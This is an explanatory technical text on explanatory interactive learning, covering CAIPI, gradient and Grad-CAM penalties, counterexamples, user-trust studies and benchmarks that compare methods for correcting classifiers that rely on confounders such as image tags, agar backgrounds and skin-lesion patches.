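CAIPI starts with a small set L of labelled examples, a large pool U of unlabelled ones and a budget of T rounds. In words, the lines are:

1. Train a classifier f on L.
2. Begin the loop.
3. Choose an example x from U.
4. Compute the prediction, ŷ = f(x).
5. Compute an explanation of that prediction.
6. Show the person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
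7. Collect the correct label y and an explanation correction C.
8. Turn C into counterexamples.
9. Add x, its label and the counterexamples to L.
10. Remove x from U, along with any counterexamples that U happens to contain.
11. Retrain f on the enlarged L.
12. Go back to line 3, unless the budget has run out or f is good enough.
13. Return f.

Without the predictions, explanations and counterexamples, this would be ordinary active learning. For line 3, Teso and Kersting used standard selection rules, such as picking the example nearest to the classifier's decision boundary. For line 5, LIME draws its altered copies at random and can give different explanations of the same prediction, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the parts it picked most often.

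The correction in line 7 has a narrow definition:

C = {j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the person believes part j is irrelevant}.

Here wⱼ is the weight that LIME gives to part j of the example, such as a word or a patch of an image. A person can therefore reject only what LIME has highlighted. If LIME misses a confounder, as it missed the flower measurements in Iris-Cancer, nobody can correct it. People also cannot add a relevant part that the classifier does not use.

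Each round ends in one of three outcomes. In this table, c is the number of counterexamples that CAIPI makes for each rejected part.

| Outcome | Example | What the person supplies | Examples added to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | "Horse", with the horse highlighted | Nothing further | 1 |
| Wrong | "Car", with the tag highlighted | The label "horse" | 1 |
| Right for the wrong reasons | "Horse", with the tag and some sky highlighted | Marks on the tag and the sky | 1 + 2c |

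When the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting treat the explanation as wrong too, and ask only for the correct label. This loses some information, since the highlighted tag might show where the mistake came from. But a rejected explanation would be hard to interpret. A classifier can mislabel a horse as a cow while relying on the right part of the picture, and marking the animal as irrelevant would make things worse.

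Explanations may also be very poor in the first few rounds, when the classifier has seen few examples. In their 2018 version, Teso and Kersting warned that such explanations could draw people's attention to irrelevant details, and suggested hiding explanations until after some initial rounds.

### How a correction becomes training data

For each rejected part in C, CAIPI makes c copies of the example, alters that part in each copy and keeps the label, which gives c × |C| counterexamples. Suppose someone rejects the sky and the tag in the lower left corner of a horse picture, and c is 3. CAIPI adds three copies with a different sky and three with a different lower left corner, all labelled "horse". Fifty such corrections would add 300 counterexamples to the 50 original pictures.

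The altered part can take a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. The last option fails if the whole class shares the confounder. If every horse picture had the same tag in the corner, a corner copied from another horse picture would contain the tag too.

Teso and Kersting use a linear classifier, such as the two-input horse classifier from the previous section, to explain why the copies help. With a constant b added, its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ stands for the horse and x₂ for the tag. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the smallest weights, usually measured by the sum of their squares, that give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1.

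The training set has one picture of a horse with a tag (1, 1) and one picture with neither (0, 0). The best solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and b = −1, which weights the horse and the tag equally. When a person rejects the tag, CAIPI adds a copy of the horse picture without the tag (1, 0), still labelled "horse". The old weights give this copy a score of 0, which is too low. The smallest weights that satisfy all three examples are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, with b still −1, so the classifier no longer uses the tag.

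The same thing happens with more features. Take two counterexamples from the same picture that both score exactly 1. Subtracting one score from the other gives

w · (δ − δ′) = 0,

where δ and δ′ are the changes that CAIPI made to the original. The two copies differ only in the irrelevant part, so the weights on that part must cancel out. With enough different copies, this can only happen if those weights are zero.

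In a linear model, the gradient for an input is its weight, so Ross and colleagues' penalty works towards the same result. In a deep network, counterexamples also cover larger changes to an input than the penalty does, but they make the training set bigger.

### Tests on images and text

Teso and Kersting first tested the counterexamples without the rest of the loop. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 images of clothing and similar products in ten classes, and added a small square to a random corner of each image, choosing the shades as in Decoy MNIST. They gave every training image one, three or five counterexamples, in which random values replaced the decoy pixels.

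| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

One counterexample per image brought most of the benefit. Going from three to five made the training set 50% larger but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

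These conditions favoured the method, because the researchers knew where the squares were and gave them random values, much as in the test set. Someone who had noticed only that "something in the corner" seemed important would have had to guess how it might vary in other pictures.

The next test used the full loop on the five-by-five coloured images from the previous section, in which the corner rule and the top-row rule fit every label equally well. Each of the classifier's 300 features recorded whether a particular pair of pixels had the same colour, not what the colours were. The researchers chose one of the two rules as the correct one, simulated corrections that followed it, and checked whether the classifier moved towards it.

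The outcome depended on the type of SVM. Corrections hardly affected an L2 SVM, which minimises the sum of squared weights and so favours spreading weight across many features. For example, two weights of 1 give a sum of 2, while a single weight of 2 gives 4. With only two features, as in the horse example, a counterexample can leave an L2 SVM with a single solution. With 300 features, there are many ways to fit the counterexamples, and the classifier kept using a mixture of both rules.

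An L1 SVM minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead. Spreading weight over more features doesn't reduce this sum, and most weights end up at zero. Without corrections, this classifier relied more on the top-row rule, which takes fewer comparisons between pixels. It shifted clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections favoured that rule, and learned the top-row rule faster when they favoured that one. Ross and colleagues' neural network had relied more on the corner rule on the same kind of images, so the rule a model learns by default depends on the model as well as the data.

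Teso and Kersting conclude that corrections can steer a classifier to the right rule as long as the classifier can represent that rule clearly. The L2 SVM could in principle represent either rule, but it struggled because nothing in its training favoured using one rule alone.

For text, they returned to the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. They removed the headers and footers, which had contained the best-known confounders, and trained a logistic regression classifier. A statistical procedure selected about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated annotator rejected any other word that LIME highlighted. They generated the counterexamples with a method adapted from Zaidan and colleagues' work on annotator rationales. With corrections, the highlighted words matched the selected ones better throughout, on both the posts chosen for labelling and the test posts.

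This is weaker evidence than the Fashion-MNIST result because it measures the same explanations that the corrections targeted. Also, the relevant words came from a statistical procedure that could not distinguish proper reasons from confounders that predicted the label.

### The sugar beet leaves

In all these tests, the researchers had either planted the confounder or defined the right answer themselves. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, including Teso and Kersting, applied explanatory interactive learning to a confounder that nobody had planned.

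The task was to detect Cercospora leaf spot, the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. Plant scientists cut discs 2 cm across from healthy and infected leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They imaged each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which measures reflected light at many wavelengths, some of them invisible to people. The dataset had 2,410 images, including 504 of healthy leaves. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

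A convolutional network reached 99% accuracy on these images. The figure is a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would give 50%. Such a high score was suspicious for a difficult task. The researchers examined the network with Grad-CAM, an explainer for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell still corresponds to a place in the picture. Grad-CAM works as follows:

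1. Take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each map, and average it over the map. This gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

For healthy leaves, the heat maps covered large areas of the leaf. For infected leaves, they covered the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected discs reflected light differently from agar under healthy ones, so the network had found a real difference, but one that would be useless on a plant in a field.

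A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned her decision into a mask for every image, with 0 on the leaf and 1 everywhere else. They then trained the network again with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty:

λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂(Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂hₙ_d)².

The main change is to replace the input values x with h, the values in the last convolutional layer. The penalty therefore acts on the layer that Grad-CAM uses, where each value describes a larger visual pattern rather than a single pixel. The weights cₖ compensate for the unequal numbers of healthy and infected leaves.

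After this training, the heat maps highlighted the leaves and, on infected leaves, often the disease spots. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. Some loss was to be expected, because the agar was a reliable clue in the test images too. The researchers had no images without the confounder, so they made some by replacing each test image's background with a uniform value. They tried two values, both averages from the training data.

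| Background of the test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better with both backgrounds, which is good evidence that its behaviour had changed. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the advantage was 32 percentage points with one background and only 6 with the other. The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied on the agar to some extent, or the artificial images may have been too unlike its training images.

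This test matters all the more because the researchers trained with different values of the penalty strength, λ₁, and chose 20 for its good heat maps. They could not then use the same heat maps as independent evidence of success.

The correction did not work fully on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still used the background in some cases, even though the researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000. They attribute this to the missing wavelengths. In the hyperspectral images, light reflected by the leaf beyond the visible range gave the network a good alternative to the agar background for recognising the disease.

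Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the horse photographs with source tags. They trained a network on five PASCAL VOC classes (horse, cat, bird, bus and dog), and its explanations for horses highlighted the tag. After training with a penalty on the tag's location, the highlighting disappeared and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The researchers took this as a successful correction, but the evidence is weaker than for the leaves, because the fall could mean that the network had lost a useful clue or that the penalty had harmed it in some other way. Cutting the tags out of the test pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

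### Confounders that nobody can mark

The agar and the tags each occupy a definite area, so a person can mark them. Stammer (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, points out that some confounders cannot be identified from a heat map, and uses feedback about objects and their properties instead. A heat map over a large red cube, for example, would look the same whether the classifier relied on its size, its colour or its shape.

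Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, encountered this problem in tissue images from a toxicity test on rats. The task is to distinguish two stages of ovarian follicles by the cell layers around the egg. Later-stage follicles are usually larger, so a classifier that judged only by size would be right on 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of size and stage would be only 50%, because it would get every small late-stage follicle and every large early-stage one wrong.

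Their method reverses the order of work in CAIPI. An image generator alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the true class has changed. If the follicle has only grown, its class has not changed, and the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label. The teacher needs to know about follicles but does not need to name the confounder or find it on a map.

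With this method, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The best of five other methods reached 79.8%, even though those methods used information about which images contained the confounder. On images of faces where a copyright tag correlated with smiling, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. A rival method that penalises gradients did slightly better on one of the five datasets, which contains images of possible cancer tissue from different hospitals.

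### Explanations and trust

Besides accuracy, Teso and Kersting wanted CAIPI to lead people to trust a classifier when it deserved trust and to distrust it otherwise. To test this, they showed 17 students three sessions in which a program seemed to learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. An image was positive if both top corners were white. Each session had five rounds, with wrong predictions in the first three and correct ones in the last two.

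The three sessions differed only in their explanations. One session had none, one had explanations whose two highlighted pixels settled on the top corners from the fourth round, and one had explanations whose highlighted pixels never settled there. After each session, the 17 students answered three yes-or-no questions, and the table shows how many said yes.

| Session | It learned to classify correctly | It learned the correct rule | I would like to check 10 more images |
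|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Explanations that became correct | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Explanations that stayed wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The predictions were identical in all three sessions, so the explanations must account for much of the difference. Wrong explanations even made students doubt the predictions, although the last two predictions were correct. But the study had only 17 students, all from one course, and each saw every version, which made the differences between versions easy to notice.

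Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study and ran it with 106 people recruited through Facebook and a computer science student forum. Each person now saw only one version. Thirty-three saw no explanations, 36 saw explanations that became correct, and 37 saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule. Everyone viewed 30 images while the simulated classifier's accuracy rose in three stages from 50% to 100%, then filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation.

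Trust differed between the versions (F(2, 99) = 10.10, p < 0.001). It was lower with wrong explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.0003) or with none (p = 0.0016). Trust did not differ significantly between correct explanations and none. People familiar with AI trusted the classifier somewhat more than others did, whichever version they saw (an average of 2.82 against 2.51 on a five-point scale, p = 0.009).

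After each stage, participants also rated how much they trusted that the classifier had learned the correct rule. Trust grew with the classifier's accuracy among participants who saw correct explanations or none. It did not change significantly among those who saw wrong explanations, even after ten correct predictions in a row.

The larger study therefore supports only half of what the students' answers had suggested, since wrong explanations clearly lowered trust but correct ones did not reliably raise it. In both studies the researchers wrote the explanations, so participants were reacting to how plausible these looked. They would presumably have trusted an unfaithful explanation just as much if it pointed to the top corners. Participants also watched someone else supply labels and made no corrections themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about how much a person would trust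 a model after spending an hour rejecting highlighted pixels.

### The simulated annotator

A program also made most of the corrections in the other experiments. For Fashion-MNIST, the coloured images and the newsgroup posts, it always gave the correct label, rejected every wrongly highlighted part and never rejected a relevant one. Such simulations are common in active learning because they are easy to run and repeat. The sugar beet study involved a real expert, but she made one general decision about the background, which the researchers applied to every image.

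These experiments therefore measure what a classifier can do with perfect corrections. They do not show whether a person would recognise the confounder in an explanation, mark all of it and do so consistently over hundreds of examples. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when the corrections may be unreliable. Schramowski and colleagues say the method assumes faithful explanations and faithful feedback from the user, and they call the number of interactions needed an open question. They also found right and wrong reasons harder to define for text than for images.

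Bender and colleagues compared different teachers on simple pictures of a square against a background. Feedback from a human improved the classifier, as did feedback from a program that knew where the relevant area was, but the best teacher was a model trained on data without the confounder. When the researchers accepted or rejected altered pictures at random, the classifier fell to the level of guessing, so the benefit came from the judgements rather than the extra pictures. The human taught only on this simple task.

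Studies of real annotators suggest their errors would not be random. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared people who saw a model's predictions and explanations with people who saw only predictions or neither. Explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and gave them more to say in their feedback. They also increased the mental workload and made people more likely to agree with the model. In a loop like CAIPI, this bias would make people too ready to accept a wrong reason. The work also gets harder over time, because a better model selects more doubtful examples.

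The choice of examples causes another problem, which Teso himself helped to identify. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, note that when selection by uncertainty passes over confident mistakes, the person sees no explanations of them either, and may form too good an opinion of the classifier. They call this narrative bias and measure it as

(1/T) Σₜ Lₜ(xₜ) − R_T,

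where Lₜ(xₜ) is the error on the example shown in round t and R_T is the classifier's true error rate after T rounds. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of the examples that a person sees and on 20% of all examples, the narrative bias is −0.15, and the negative sign means that the person has seen too rosy a picture.

In one demonstration, the researchers scattered 100 red points in 25 clusters among 941 blue ones. After 140 rounds, the selection rule was still picking points only around the clusters it had already found. They propose summarising the whole classifier as a short list of rules and letting the person look for examples that break them. A doctor could check a rule such as "patients aged 39 to 48 with alkaline phosphate above 73 will die" without waiting for a suitable patient to come up. Reading such rules takes more effort than checking one explanation, so they suggest alternating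 between the two. They also tested the idea with simulated supervisors.

Finally, people may misjudge whether their corrections are working. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked 144 people to review a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each answer. One group corrected the highlighted words, another corrected only the answers and rated the words, and a third gave no feedback meant to affect the program. The researchers told the first two groups that the program would update itself after each round, and made them wait 45 seconds for each supposed update. But the program never changed, and it was right 80% of the time in every round.

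All three groups' estimates of the program's accuracy rose from each round to the next, and the group that corrected words did not differ significantly from the others. A repeat of the study with 94 students, who saw the passages in varying orders, again found higher estimates in the last round than in the first. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the program's way of reasoning.

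An experiment with pictures had the opposite result. 107 people reviewed a program that detected faces, and their estimates of its accuracy fell over time, although its actual accuracy too stayed at 80%. Those who redrew the boxes around faces thought the program had worsened more than did those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues think the two experiments differed because a missed face is a clear error, while choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion.

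Line 12 of CAIPI ends the loop when the classifier is good enough. A person who judged this by impression could reject words for an hour and then stop, satisfied, even though the classifier had not changed.

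## Six correction methods compared

Since people can misjudge whether a correction has worked, researchers need some way to measure it. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, proposed a score for this purpose and used it to compare six methods on the same data. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on test accuracy and on looking through heat maps. Five of the six methods add a term to the training loss, and the sixth adds training data:

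- The gradient penalty is the one Ross and colleagues introduced, which acts on input gradients.
- The Grad-CAM penalty does the same to the marked part of a Grad-CAM heat map.
- RBR ("right for the better reasons") multiplies input gradients by influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the model, and penalises the product.
- CDEP splits the network's output, layer by layer, into a share due to the marked region and a share due to everything else, and penalises the first share.
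- HINT is a reward. The person marks the proper evidence, such as the digit, and training pulls the Grad-CAM map towards it.
- Counterexamples are the altered copies from CAIPI.

The researchers abbreviate input gradients as "IG". Elsewhere, "IG" usually stands for Integrated Gradients, a different explainer that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

### The wrong-reason score

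The score is the share of a known confounder's area that an explanation marks as important:

WR(X, M) = sum(b(norm⁺(E(X))) ∘ M) / sum(M).

E(X) is the explanation of image X, and M is a mask that is 1 at each pixel of the confounder and 0 elsewhere. The function norm⁺ sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to between 0 and 1. Then b sets every pixel above a threshold to 1 and every other pixel to 0. The threshold can be the average pixel value over all the explanations in the test set. The symbol ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel, which removes everything outside the confounder. The grey square in Decoy MNIST has 16 pixels, so if four of them exceed the threshold, the score is 25%.

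The score treats a pixel just above the threshold the same as one far above it. It also ignores negative values, so a square that counts against the predicted digit scores zero. Friedrich and colleagues add that a low score does not prove the model uses the right reason, because it could use a different wrong one.

### Results on Decoy MNIST

The researchers trained a small convolutional network with each method and supplied a correct mask for every training image. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

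| Method | Test accuracy | Score with input gradients | Score with Grad-CAM | Score with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

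Every method recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, compared with the 98.8% reached by a network trained on images without squares. The explanation scores are harder to interpret. The gradient penalty cut the score from 23.1 to 0.0 with input gradients, the explainer it uses in training, but only from 59.8 to 32.1 with LIME. The Grad-CAM penalty likewise did best with Grad-CAM. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer. Because of it, a good score from the explainer used in training is weak evidence that a method worked.

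The researchers respond to this worry by pointing out that scores under the other explainers improved too. The gradient penalty doesn't use Grad-CAM or LIME, yet it cut the Grad-CAM score by about two thirds and the LIME score by almost half. Counterexamples don't optimise any explainer, and they lowered all three scores. This is a good argument, because LIME doesn't use gradients, so a network that had only learned to keep its gradients small on the square would not be expected to score better under it. However, the researchers also inspected 200 heat maps for each combination of method and explainer, and concluded that the methods worked reliably only with their own explainer.

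HINT had the opposite problem. Its accuracy rose by almost 18 points while its score with Grad-CAM, its own explainer, got worse. (A later paper by the same group gives HINT's input-gradient score as 21.9 with the same standard deviation, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

### Why LIME might still highlight the square

One possibility is that the network still uses the square. As with the models that hid their reliance on gender, gradients of zero at the training points would not rule this out, and an invented example illustrates how. Let s be the shade of the square and u = (255 − s)/25, which gives back the digit for every training image, and suppose that part of a network computes

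h(s) = u − sin(2πu)/(2π).

The sine is zero whenever u is a whole number, so h equals the digit at each of the ten shades. The derivative of h with respect to s is −(1 − cos 2πu)/25, which is also zero at those shades.

| Shade | h | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 205 (digit 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 192.5 (between the two) | 2.5 | −0.08 |
| 180 (digit 3) | 3 | 0 |

The function is a smooth staircase with a flat step at every shade in the training data, so its penalty is exactly zero even though it predicts the digit perfectly from the square. LIME would detect this dependence because greying out the square can move the shade across several steps at once.

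This only illustrates what the penalty permits. The corrected network had probably not learned such a function, since on test images with random shades it did as well as a network trained without squares.

The remaining highlights may instead come from the explainer. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell images with one cross from images with two. A mark in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in testing. For one network, the researchers shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses during training, so it could not learn to use the mark. That network did well on the test, yet its explanations still highlighted the mark. Some of the 32.1 under LIME could likewise come from the explainer. Comparing it with the LIME score of a network trained without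 squares would help settle this, but Friedrich and colleagues report only that network's accuracy.

To address the staircase, a penalty can cover more than the training points. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalise the largest gradient in a region around each training image, changing only the masked pixels. In the invented example, looking 12.5 shades to either side would find the steep part. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a neural network, so they tried approximating it with random samples, a step-by-step search, and a calculated upper limit.

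On their version of Decoy MNIST, the lowest accuracy on any group of images was 22.4% without correction, 85.4% with the ordinary gradient penalty and 94.7% with the upper limit. They also planted decoys in film reviews, where average accuracy rose from 50.0% without correction to 71.4% with the ordinary penalty and 86.8% with the search. The results also depend on the approximation. On the plant images, random sampling gave 67.2%, below the uncorrected network's 70.8%, while the upper limit gave 82.7%.

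### Combining explainers

Another response is to train with several explainers at once. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, used the loss

L = L_pred + Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ,

where L_pred is the ordinary loss on the answers, Lᵢ is the penalty from explainer i and λᵢ is its strength. On Decoy MNIST, they compared single penalties with combinations. The four middle columns give wrong-reason scores.

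| Penalties | Input gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| Gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Gradient and Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
| Gradient, Grad-CAM and RBR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 27.9 | 98.3 |

Combining penalties lowered several explainers' scores at once, but accuracy had already recovered and did not improve further. LIME's score stayed well above zero, ending between 27.3 and 33.1 for all 16 combinations tested on this dataset, including some with rewards or counterexamples. Methods this different would probably leave the model relying on the square to different degrees, so the narrow range looks more like a floor set by LIME or by the threshold than a measure of real reliance.

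Using more explainers also takes more computation. In the first paper, training took 96 seconds without correction, 178 with counterexamples, 492 with the gradient penalty and 1,009 with RBR.

### Skin lesions

The benchmark's third dataset contains about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, again with coloured patches as the known confounder. The uncorrected network scored 88.4% accuracy on test images without patches. No method improved on that, and RBR lowered it to 80.3%.

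Most of the explanations still improved. The Grad-CAM penalty left accuracy at 88.4% but reduced the wrong-reason score from 35.2 to 0.9 when measured with Grad-CAM, from 33.2 to 11.9 with input gradients, and from 63.6 to 34.7 with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues regard this as a success because they value better explanations for their own sake. But if the network had stopped relying on the patches, it should have behaved differently on some images.

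They also report accuracy on a second test set, in which the non-cancerous images did have patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0%, 4.6 points more than without patches. The gap was 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty and 6.1 with the gradient penalty. The researchers conclude that the networks still used the patches to some extent. Heo and colleagues suggest that lesions photographed with a patch are easier to classify anyway because they appear at a smaller scale, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the Grad-CAM penalty hardly changed the gap, although it removed nearly all the highlighting.

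The corrected explanations did reveal one possible confounder that the researchers had not known about. With the patches penalised, heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs.

### Corrections that should have no effect

A gain in accuracy is evidence for a correction only if a meaningless correction would not have produced it. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues gave each method arbitrary masks, which marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom of the image that covered neither the digit nor the square. They also tried incomplete masks, which covered half the square or, for HINT, half the digit. The figures are changes in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points.

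| Method | Arbitrary mask | Incomplete mask | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

Most of CDEP's benefit came from something other than the content of the correction. On Decoy FashionMNIST, which has clothing instead of digits, it gained 12.2 points from arbitrary masks and 18.4 from correct ones. The researchers question whether anyone should use it. RBR's results with arbitrary masks varied widely between runs, apparently because training sometimes collapsed to guessing. For the gradient penalty and counterexamples, accuracy depended on marking the right area, as it should.

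A similar check had already cast doubt on HINT in visual question answering, the task it was designed for. In this task, a model answers questions about pictures, and it can often guess the answer from the question alone because some answers are more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises such guessing by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. HINT and a related method, SCR, train the model to be more sensitive to the parts of the picture that people consider relevant, and both had raised accuracy by eight to ten points.

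Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with misleading cues. They made irrelevant cues by reversing the human ratings, so that the least important regions were rated the most important.

| Cues used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
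| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changing every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random cues were not statistically significant. On about 90% of test questions, a model trained on relevant cues and one trained on irrelevant or random cues were either both right or both wrong.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the extra loss kept the model from fitting the training data so closely. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and the model relied less on which answers were common. To test this explanation, they replaced the cues with a term that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to only 1% of the data gave an accuracy of 48.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same between training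 and testing, HINT and SCR with relevant cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

The models' correct answers depended on a relevant region more often after training with relevant cues than after training with other cues. Even then, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) defend visual grounding methods by arguing that tests of them were unfair. The models receive a list of objects from a separate detector, which often misses or misidentifies the ones a question is about. In the GQA dataset, only 30% of training questions came with all the necessary objects. Researchers also usually chose which objects to use as cues by position alone, which gave an average of 5.4 objects per question. Only 2.6 remained when the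 objects' identities were also checked.

Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and chose cues by content as well as position. They then tested the models on questions with complete information and a changed distribution of answers. HINT raised accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with a loss of 1.1 points under the usual conditions. VisFIS, which combines several training terms, raised accuracy by 6.3 points instead of 1.7. VisFIS did 2.4 points worse when cues were chosen by position alone, which suggests that the content of the correction mattered. HINT did only 0.7 points worse, so this evidence is weaker for HINT, the method that Shrestha and colleagues had tested.

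VisFIS has four terms. Two act on the explanation. Alignment makes it match the relevant region, and invariance, the term most like the gradient penalty, penalises importance outside that region. The other two change the input. Sufficiency trains the model to answer from the relevant region alone, and uncertainty discourages confident answers when that region is missing. *VisFIS* (2022) describes a test that gave random regions to one term at a time. This hurt performance most for sufficiency and not at all for invariance, so invariance did not depend on correctly marked regions in that experiment. On Decoy MNIST, however, arbitrary masks gave the gradient penalty only a small part of its usual gain.

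### Rewards, penalties and the number of corrections

Friedrich and colleagues argue that people usually find it easier to recognise a wrong reason than to specify all the right ones. Rewarding the right reason also doesn't prevent a model from using the confounder as well. On Decoy FashionMNIST, HINT had no effect: its test accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.3% for the uncorrected network and 89.4% for the gradient penalty. But HINT gained 21 points there when its masks covered only half of each item, so unstable training may partly explain its failure.

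Penalties have the opposite limitation, because a model that stops using one confounder may start using another. On the skin photographs, HINT's heat maps highlighted the lesion more reliably than those of the gradient penalty, which had shifted to the dark corners.

Using both kinds of feedback, by combining HINT with the Grad-CAM penalty, lowered the Grad-CAM score on Decoy MNIST from HINT's 46.8 to 3.0. However, test accuracy was 94.6%, lower than with either method alone.

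*Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) lets a person say how much a feature should contribute, not only whether it should count. Suppose a model correctly values a house at 300,000 euros, and an expert thinks the garden accounts for 40,000 of that. The method adds a copy of the house without a garden, priced at 260,000. If the expert had put the garden's contribution at zero, the copy would keep the original price, as in CAIPI. In a linear model, one such correction is enough to fix that feature's weight. In most of the experiments, however, the correct contributions came from a known formula or a fully trained model, and few experts could supply such exact numbers.

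The methods also differ in how many corrections they need. In the Friedrich benchmark, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks for 60,000 training images, while counterexamples needed many more. Ghitu and colleagues found that their methods could work with masks for 20% of the training images. Friedrich and colleagues also tested introducing the correction after 50 passes through the data, when the network had already learned to use the squares. Most methods still worked, but CDEP and RBR did not.

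These figures probably understate the difficulty of correcting a model in practice. Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each loss term based on the model's accuracy on test images with random shades, and the chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000. Someone who has just noticed a confounder is unlikely to have such a test set.

### A benchmark from 2026

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the four VisFIS terms separately on pictures of clothing placed over photographic backgrounds. They planted three kinds of confounder: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, and a colour cast over the whole picture. Each matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained two kinds of network and tested them on pictures where the confounder was random.

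The terms that acted on explanations improved them more than they improved accuracy. They raised the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which trains on the clothing alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the explanations less. As in the earlier benchmark, the improvements in explanations carried over well to gradient-based explainers but only weakly to LIME and other methods that alter the input.

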